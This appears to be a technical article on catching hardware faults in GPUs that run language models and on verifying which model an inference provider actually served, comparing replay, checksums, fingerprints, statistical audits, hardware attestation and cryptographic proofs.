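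Meta now uses three systems. Fleetscanner runs tests during firmware upgrades and repairs, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. In that time, a group of GPUs answering ten requests per second would produce 39 to 52 million answers. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days, but a short test has less time to trigger a rare fault. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which programs fail unusually often, without running tests. Meta reports that it outperformed test-based methods by 41 per cent.

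*ITHICA* (2026) turns ordinary programs into CPU tests by adding checks to individual instructions. It relies on the finding that the most troublesome defects produce inconsistent errors, so a core can give different results for the same computation. On defective CPUs, these checks outperformed the industry's standard ones.

Zheng and colleagues report that known-answer tests missed more than 60 per cent of ByteDance's defective GPUs. The table shows how many of the confirmed defective GPUs each method found.

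| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Watching the training loss and the size of weight adjustments | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Checking values in the training program against calculated limits | 50% |
| SDCHunter, which replays the real work | 100% |

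Stress tests often lack the particular data and sequence of operations that trigger a fault. Even a workload that can trigger the fault may need to be run many times before it does. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If each run has a 1 in 50 chance of exposing the fault, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten runs will all miss it.

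### Replaying the work that went wrong

When a training job crashes strangely or its loss jumps, ByteDance's in-house system, SDCHunter, restarts the job from a saved state on each half of the cluster with the same data. ByteDance fixes the order of every sum during training, so healthy halves should produce identical bits. SDCHunter compares hashes of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If the hashes differ and it is unclear which half is right, a third copy is run on spare machines to find out.

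The job can resume within an hour without the suspect machines. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on those machines and on a group of healthy machines, and looks for the first number that differs. This identifies the defective GPU in under an hour more, a task that used to take engineers days.

The hashing adds less than 4 per cent to the running time, and fixing the order of sums adds no measurable time. Checking more often slows a run much more. When Zheng and colleagues checked the output of every kernel, a run took almost eight times as long.

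The 100 per cent in the table is probably too high. ByteDance uses SDCHunter to confirm that a GPU is defective, so a GPU that SDCHunter missed might never have reached the list. In a separate test, SDCHunter found 91 per cent of injected errors.

### Checking all the time

SDCHunter starts only after something has visibly gone wrong, whereas AEGIS, Lei and colleagues' detector, checks the arithmetic throughout training. AEGIS found the 18 ByteDance incidents described earlier.

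Many of AEGIS's checks add little computation because they use work that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs discard some results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions, and any difference means that one of them is wrong. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. It also exposed a software bug that wrote data to the wrong part of memory.

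Checksums, which test whether the result of a matrix multiplication is consistent with its inputs, and warnings about unusual checksum results detected the other six incidents. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS saves a small part of the inputs and outputs and repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU is waiting for other work. It reports an error only if the repeated result has different bits, so a false alarm uses a little computing time but does not stop the job.

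In production, AEGIS ran the checksums on only a sample of operations, which kept the slowdown in training to 0.86 per cent. In tests without sampling, the average slowdown was 1.6 to 2.4 per cent, depending on the type of checksum. AEGIS is known to have missed only one faulty GPU, which made its error in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

The researchers also compared AEGIS with the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. AEGIS detected all eight, while the diagnostics found two after running for hours. These were difficult cases, since all eight had passed strict stress tests before entering service. In earlier work at ByteDance, such diagnostics caught about 70 per cent of faulty machines.

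### What an inference fleet could use

Known-answer tests also work on inference servers, and Meta runs its three systems across its AI infrastructure. As in training, a chip may pass the test and still fail on real requests.

Replay should be easier in inference than in training, because many servers hold identical copies of a model and an operator could replay a request on another GPU. Deciding which requests to replay is harder, since inference has no loss curve that could reveal a fault.

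Replaying a random 1 per cent of requests would find the worst chips quickly but miss most of the others, and would add about 1 per cent to the computing bill. A chip that fails on every request would show up after about 100 requests. A chip that makes one error in 1,100 hours would run for an average of 110,000 hours, or more than 12 years, before the sample included one of its errors.

AEGIS would lose its most productive method during inference, because inference has no backward pass and so doesn't compute the same results twice. Its checksum for attention also depends on the backward pass, but its checksum for ordinary matrix multiplication would still work.

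Meta describes another method for inference, in which the operator records the usual range of outputs for each neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) and checks for outputs outside it. Meta considers this resource-intensive but says it can work on a sample of requests. Meta gives no detection rate.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix A, which represents the tokens, by a matrix of weights W. Each entry of the product C is

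Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Wₖⱼ.

Adding up column j of C and changing the order of the sums gives

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ Aᵢₖ) Wₖⱼ.

Multiplying the column sums of A by W must give the column sums of the product AW, so the chip can compute the same numbers in two ways.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its column sums are 62 and 72. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by W gives

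4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the check fails.

Errors can cancel out. If the 19 also became 15, the first column would again add up to 62, but checking the rows as well would expose the errors. The row sums of W are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, the correct row sums of the product. With both errors, the rows add up to 37 and 97. If only the 43 is wrong, the row and column checks together show that the error is in the second row and first column, and that the value there is 4 too high.

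The column check effectively adds one row to A, which means 0.1 per cent more multiplications for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. When the model generates a single answer, A has only one row at each step, so the check repeats the whole multiplication. The row check avoids this because the weights stay fixed, so the server can compute their row sums once and keep them.

### Why small errors pass

In exact arithmetic, any difference between the two sums would mean an error, but on a real chip rounding also causes small differences. Suppose a column contains two entries whose exact value is 257. Bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so the chip stores both as 256 and the column adds up to 512. The other calculation, done in 32 bits, gives 514.

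The operator has to allow a difference of at least 2 here, or the check will raise an alarm on a healthy chip. But if a fault changes one of the stored numbers from 256 to 260, the column adds up to 516. That is also 2 away from 514, so the check misses the fault.

The usual formula for the tolerance multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the relative size of a rounding step, and it is valid only when the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the result is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula can't be used for bfloat16 sums of this length.

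*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) set the tolerance by experiment instead. Khosla collected about 80 million row differences from healthy bfloat16 multiplications on one older GPU, then chose a limit that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. The next table shows what this check caught when Khosla flipped one bit in the finished product.

| Flipped bit | Caught |
|---|---|
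| Exponent | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Sign | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Upper fraction bits | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

The check fell short of the 90 per cent target that Khosla had set for exponent bits before collecting any data. Flipping two or four of the lowest fraction bits at once made no difference. An early version of the analysis also missed some of the most extreme errors because it treated infinite or undefined results as below the limit.

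Even one false alarm per million multiplications is a lot for a language model. A model with 32 layers and eight multiplications in each would cause about one false alarm in every 3,900 prompts of 4,096 tokens. In the earlier example of a group with a defective chip, a real error occurred once in 40 million answers. A server that rejected an answer at every alarm would therefore reject mostly good ones, so AEGIS recomputes the suspicious part before it reports anything.

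Tests on real defective hardware are less encouraging. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on the defective machines they studied at Amazon. Khosla reports that the checksums missed the errors on 14 of the 15 machines, which Ma and colleagues attributed to errors too small to distinguish from rounding. They used 32-bit arithmetic because checksums in bfloat16 raised false alarms on healthy machines. Some defects appear only in certain number formats, so this choice may have affected the result.

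Lei and colleagues reduced the rounding problem with AEGIS, which computes its checksum from the GPU's 32-bit running totals before the GPU rounds the results to bfloat16. It caught 98 per cent of injected errors that were about as large as the normal 32-bit difference. Checksums of the rounded results caught none of these errors, and caught nearly all errors only when they were roughly 10,000 times as large. All the checksum detections that ByteDance confirmed in production used the 32-bit totals. The method requires changing the multiplication kernel.

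### Range checks and selective checksums

A range check only tests whether a result is too large to be possible. The length of a row or column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. No entry in the product can be larger than the length of the longest row of A times the length of the longest column of W. In the example, these lengths are 5 and 10, so the limit is 50. The range check would catch an entry of 32,768, but it misses the wrong entry of 47, which the checksum catches.

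In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared this range check with a recent type of checksum. They flipped between 1 and 256 bits at a time in the outputs of four ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights. The range check was 99 per cent as good as the checksum at detecting faults. Both methods caught mainly large errors and missed many errors in the fraction bits, and neither raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs.

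Checksums made inference 6 to 13 per cent slower, while the range check slowed it by less than 5 per cent, and hardly at all on the larger models. These figures exclude the time spent computing the limits, which was about a third as long for the range check as for checksums.

In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the range check was only 55 per cent as effective as the checksum at detecting errors. A small error there can send a token to the wrong expert without making any number unusually large. An operator could use range checks for most of a model and keep checksums for the router, which does very little of the computation.

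Neither method examines the KV cache, so a small error that passes the check and enters the cache can affect later steps unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for checksums by using them only where errors do the most harm. They protected the multiplications that keep a token's list of numbers the same length or make it shorter, such as the down-projection. These account for 31 to 32 per cent of the matrix work. Protecting them recovered 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy lost to injected faults, depending on the model and test. The researchers counted operations and did not time a finished version, so the actual saving is uncertain.

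### Computing an answer twice

Plain duplication runs the whole request twice and compares the results. It can catch small errors that a checksum would miss, but it doubles the computation, and telling which answer is right requires a third run. Both runs must round the same way, and the second should use a different GPU, since a defective chip may repeat its mistake.

Huang and colleagues recompute only the first token of the answer, which often determines the rest. After prefill, the model processes the last token of the prompt a second time, using the existing KV cache. If the two first tokens differ, the server discards the work and starts again. In tests with arithmetic faults, this method caught 82 per cent of the faults that led to wrong answers and increased the time to the first token by 3.4 per cent.

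Most of the missed faults had damaged the KV cache during prefill. Both attempts then used the same damaged cache and produced the same wrong token. The method also does not protect against errors later in the answer. On a busy server, rounding could cause an occasional false alarm.

*RetryTrigger* (Jiao and Yu, 2026) recomputes an answer only when a small classifier flags it as suspicious. The classifier uses 11 measurements, including the probability of the top token, its lead over the second and the time taken. In tests on seven small models of up to seven billion weights, this reduced corrupted outputs from single bit flips by an average of 93 per cent. For the largest model, the share of faulty runs with a corrupted output fell from 7 to 0.63 per cent.

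The paper's overhead figure of 4.1 per cent is the share of runs that the system repeated when every run contained a fault. On healthy hardware nearly all repeats would be false alarms, which averaged 0.24 per cent. Running the classifier adds far more time. Even with the faster of two settings for each model, the measured time rose by between 12 and 180 per cent. For the largest model it rose by 38 per cent, from 0.78 to 1.08 seconds.

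Most of the injected faults that mattered produced infinities or NaNs, so a much simpler check might have caught many of them. Jiao and Yu also cite results for FT2, a range check that takes its limits from the first token and applies them to the rest of the answer. FT2 reduced corrupted outputs by about 93 per cent and added 3.4 per cent to the running time. The two systems were tested differently, so the similar reductions don't show that they are equally good.

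### Catching a deliberate change to the weights

If an attacker alters a stored weight, the GPU still multiplies correctly, but by the wrong number. Suppose the 7 in W becomes 9. The product now has the rows (23, 22) and (51, 50), with column sums of 74 and 72. The column check multiplies 4 and 6 by the altered W and also gets 74 and 72, so it doesn't detect the change.

The row check can catch altered weights if the server computed the row sums of W before the weights were altered. Based on those stored sums, 11 and 15, the product's row sums should be 41 and 93. The altered weights give 45 and 101, so the check fails. But a small change could fall within the rounding tolerance, and an attacker could make two changes that cancel. For example, changing the 7 to 9 and the 8 to 6 leaves the row sum at 15.

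A cryptographic hash of the weights does not have these weaknesses. The operator computes it from a clean copy and stores it somewhere the attacker can't reach. If even one bit changes, the hash will almost certainly be completely different. The other methods vary in how well they would detect an altered weight:

| Method | Would it reveal an altered weight? |
|---|---|
| Known-answer tests of the chip | No, because they don't use the model's weights |
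| Range check | Only if the change produces impossibly large results |
| Repeating the request or first token on the same GPU | No, because both runs use the altered weight |
| RetryTrigger | Perhaps, if the output looks abnormal, but the retry would use the same weight |
| Repeating the request on a second server | Yes, if that server has clean weights and the change affects the answer |
| Hash of the weights | Yes, at the next check |

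The operator has to hash the weights in GPU memory, because a Rowhammer attack doesn't change the file on disk. Some serving programs convert or rearrange the weights as they load them, so the reference hash must come from a clean copy in the same form. If the server checks every ten minutes, it can give answers from altered weights for up to ten minutes before a check detects the change.

Hashing would detect bit flips like those in *PrisonBreak*, but not the change that *GPUBreach* made to NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library. A matrix checksum might catch that change, because the products would no longer match the checksum. But an attacker who controls the whole machine could disable the checksum or make the server report the old hash.

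## Trials of methods that prove which model ran

Only someone with access to the server can hash the weights in its memory. A customer can't tell from the returned text whether the provider ran the advertised model, a smaller one, or the advertised model in a less precise number format. Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of companies serving Kimi K2, an open model, found some whose use of software tools was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version's.

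An auditor who doesn't control the server can recompute some of the answers, look for statistical differences in them, obtain the hardware's signed statement of what it loaded, or require a cryptographic proof of the computation.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal numbers

A GPU processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, because prefill handles all the tokens at once. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make checking fast. The provider generates an answer as usual and, every 32 tokens, packs the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the output of the model's last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor, who has a copy of the weights, later runs the prompt and answer through the model in a single prefill and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint.

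To allow for rounding differences between GPUs, the auditor accepts a bfloat16 fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the fractions are close wherever the exponents agree. The table shows how many exponents differed in the tests.

| What changed between provider and auditor | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention program | At most 28 |
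| A hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

The method made no mistakes in these tests, but the researchers chose the limits after examining the errors of honest runs, so the lack of false alarms is less impressive. They also found only a small margin between bfloat16 and FP8, an 8-bit format that providers use to save memory and time.

A dishonest provider can also evade the check by generating the answer with a small model, then running the large model on the finished text to produce the fingerprint. The fingerprint will be correct even though the large model generated none of the text.

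### Repeating the random draw

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks how the provider chose each token. vLLM adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed and weights can repeat the draw. For each token, the auditor computes

δ = (s_v + T g_v) − (s_c + T g_c),

where c is the token the provider returned, v is the one the auditor would have picked, s is a token's score, g is its random number and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero.

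Suppose at temperature 1 "quick" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.3, while "fast" has 4.2 and 1.4. The totals are 5.3 and 5.6, so the provider should return "fast". If it returns "quick", the gap δ is 0.3. Rounding could cause a small gap like this when two totals are nearly tied, but a different model would cause larger and more frequent gaps.

With the right model, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. Most tokens also match when the provider uses a cheaper format, so the auditor has to average over many tokens. The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a group of tokens from a wrong set-up scores worse than a group from a correct one, so 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

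| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR can show that a service is running the wrong set-up, but usually not that one answer is wrong, because an answer of a few hundred tokens is often too short to judge. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal numbers, much as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and an FP8 KV cache from about 16, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC.

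In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They used greedy decoding, which needs no shared seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq's answers were close to the bfloat16 reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the FP8 format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. A high divergence score therefore doesn't prove that a provider cheated, since it shows only that something differs from the reference.

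These audits are cheap, since generating a million tokens typically costs a few dollars and an auditor needs only a sample. A provider could still pass by running the proper model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. Auditing ordinary traffic requires a shared seed and access to customers' prompts.

A bigger obstacle is that customers need the model's weights, so they can check open models this way but not closed ones such as Claude. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the client recomputes selected blocks of the model inside protected hardware and compares the results with numbers the provider recorded.

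### The floor that honest GPUs set

The auditor's tolerance has to cover every honest set-up, and some honest set-ups differ more from the reference than a dishonest one does. The table shows the value of δ that only 1 per cent of tokens exceeded.

| Provider's set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct, four H200s | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Correct, one A100 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
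| Correct, one H200 with Hugging Face software | 2.26 | 0.00 |
| FP8 weights, H200 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| FP8 KV cache, H200 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4-bit weights, H200 | 1.35 | 1.04 |

For Llama, every correct set-up was clearly different from every cheaper one. For Qwen, by this measure, an honest run on an A100 looked worse than a run on an H200 with FP8 weights, and an honest run with the Hugging Face software looked worse than one with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from the honest group for Qwen because they considered the difference too large to accept as noise. An auditor who accepted those runs would have had to tolerate much larger deviations from everyone.

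The researchers could still detect the FP8 KV cache when the honest group included A100s, using other measures and thousands of tokens. But detection takes more data when the hardware is mixed. Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token to detect an FP8 KV cache almost perfectly when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100.

The same normal variation between GPUs can hide small hardware faults. TOPLOC's limits would allow a fault that changed 20 of the 128 exponents, because honest runs on different GPUs differ by that much. Rare faults are also hard to find. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made Qwen choose at random between its two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. The average score did not reveal the bug, but a score that counted only the most extreme gaps did in samples of 10,000 tokens, which would contain about 100 of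 these random choices. A chip that makes one error in 1,100 hours would almost never make one while generating such a sample.

A provider can also exploit the tolerance. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considered a server that skips earlier tokens that receive so little attention that omitting them changes the result no more than rounding does. A provider that knew exactly which tokens to skip would save 34 to 55 per cent of the computation on prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens without exceeding the tolerance. A real provider would save less because it would have to guess.

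Exact recomputation, as in Cankaya's tests, has no such floor. But for every request, the provider would have to disclose details such as the GPU model, software and batch size, and many providers use several kinds of hardware.

### Statistical tests on the answers alone

Some tests work without fingerprints or seeds. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare a service with a reference model that the auditor runs. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks them all by how likely their tokens are under the reference model. The service's answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking if the service runs the same model, whereas answers from a different model cluster in certain places.

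Karvonen and colleagues report that this test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. They also fooled a simpler test, which measures how surprising the answers are on average, by adjusting a cheaper model's temperature until its average matched the original's. The simpler test then did little better than guessing.

The provider may also substitute a cheaper model only some of the time, or recognise test questions and answer those properly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses both tactics. If one request in ten goes to a cheaper model, the average difference is a tenth as large as if every request did. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many.

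*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces the cost of each query by asking questions with one-token answers and comparing how often each answer occurs. An audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens and doesn't require the model's weights, so it also works on closed models. The auditor needs a trusted reference, such as the developer's own service, which can be used to check a reseller but not the developer itself.

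### Attestation by the hardware

Confidential computing lets a customer check which model a server is running without inferring it from the model's answers. The customer sends the server a random number. The hardware hashes the firmware, settings and code it has loaded, then signs the hashes and the random number with the chip's secret key. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected values. If everything matches, the customer sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.

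To identify the model as well, the attested code has to hash the weights when it loads them. The hash must match exactly, so there is no tolerance to exploit. FP8 weights have a completely different hash from bfloat16 weights, even if the two versions give similar answers. Attestation also doesn't require running the model a second time, and the weights can stay secret.

The customer still has to know which hash to expect. Providers often quantize a model, converting its weights to fewer bits, and a signature on the converted file doesn't show which model it came from. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Different computers can produce slightly different files from the same model, so an auditor can't rely on repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. One compiler setting made the files identical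 on every platform tested, with a negligible loss of quality, but it was not the default as of September 2026.

With attestation, the customer trusts the chip maker instead of the provider. Song writes that the customer must rely on the maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, and that the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Physical attacks on attestation

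In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that recovered secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attacker needs physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000. The servers used DDR5, the current type of server memory. Battering RAM and WireTap, two similar attacks on the older DDR4, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

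The stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, because an attacker could use them to run AI workloads without protection while still passing attestation. A customer could then receive a valid signature for a model that never ran.

The need for physical access rules out most outside attackers. But the customer doubts the provider, and a provider that owns its servers has physical access to them. One that rents servers from a cloud company would need that company's help or a way into the data centre.

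SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix. AMD explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its technology isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. It published that notice on 28 October 2025 and had not revised it as of April 2026. For now, the defence is to control who can touch the machines, but a remote customer cannot check whether this is being done.

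### Proving the whole computation

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check the arithmetic without repeating it or trusting the hardware. The basic idea resembles the checksum for matrix multiplication, which can miss errors that cancel out. In the earlier example, two errors changed the first column of the product from 19 and 43 to 15 and 47, but the column still added up to 62.

Now suppose the customer picks random multipliers for the rows, say 1 and 3, after the provider has committed to its result. The correct column gives 19 + 3 × 43 = 148, while the altered one gives 15 + 3 × 47 = 156. The customer can compute the right value from the inputs. The rows of A, (1, 2) and (3, 4), combine to (10, 14), and multiplying by the first column of W gives 10 × 5 + 14 × 7 = 148. A provider that doesn't know the multipliers in advance can make its errors cancel only by luck.

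*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies checks of this kind to a complete language model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. It then runs the model and commits to the intermediate numbers. Random challenges, derived from these commitments, reduce the claim about the answer to a claim about the last layer, then the layer before, and so on back to the prompt. The verifier then needs to check only a few values against the commitments. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false proof has about a 1 in 2^103 chance of passing.

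Sable requires exact arithmetic, so it replaces the floating-point model with an integer version. On ordinary text, the most likely next token was the same for the integer and bfloat16 versions of Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3 per cent of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and on GSM8K. A provider has to serve the integer version because the proof doesn't apply to the original.

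On one workstation GPU, proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took 50 times as long as running the integer model and about 90 times as long as running an FP8 version in ordinary serving software. The proof was 135 megabytes and took 19 seconds to check on one CPU core.

Proofs have become much faster. An earlier system, zkLLM, has a 986-second setup. According to Solberg, this happens once per model, and zkLLM then took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. Sable was 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Ong and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zkLLM would need 23 days for a 2,000-token answer, because they counted the setup for every token.

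Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a closed model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which keeps the weights hidden. It has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. A batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens took 223 seconds on one H100. By default each proof covers only the next token, so each checked token took about nine seconds of GPU time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference.

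Other researchers save time by proving only a sample of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. Checking the revealed numbers takes 12 milliseconds, but an error elsewhere can go unnoticed.

Song samples larger pieces and keeps the ordinary floating-point model, so it again has to allow for rounding differences. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation on every answer and still pass. Detecting a provider that skips a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

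Even a complete proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to. Anyone can check Sable's commitment for an open model by recomputing it from the published weights, but customers of a closed model need some other reason to believe that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) concerns providers that commit to weights chosen to make the computation trivial.

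### A substituted model and a faulty chip

Attestation shows only what a machine loaded. *TEE.fail* lists "correctness of computation" among the guarantees expected of attestation hardware, but even a truthful attestation can't rule out a defective multiplier or a weight altered after loading.

Recomputation on another machine can catch a substituted model, an altered weight or a faulty chip, because all three change the numbers the auditor compares. But the auditor's own GPU could be faulty, so a third machine should confirm any mismatch before anyone blames the provider.

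The table compares the methods on three cases: a cheaper model, a chip that fails on every request, and a chip that makes one error in 1,100 hours.

| Method | What the customer still has to trust | Cheaper model | Chip that always fails | Chip that rarely fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a sample | The auditor and its copy of the weights | Caught if the difference exceeds honest rounding | Caught if the errors exceed honest rounding | Almost always missed |
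| Statistics on answers | The reference model or service | Large changes caught | Caught if many answers change | Missed |
| Attestation | The chip maker and everyone with physical access | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Proof of every token | The cryptography and the origin of the committed weights | Caught | Caught | Caught |

A proof of every token catches even rare errors because a provider can't produce a valid proof for a token that the correct computation would not have chosen. If an error leaves the text unchanged, the provider can repeat the computation on a working chip and prove the same answer.
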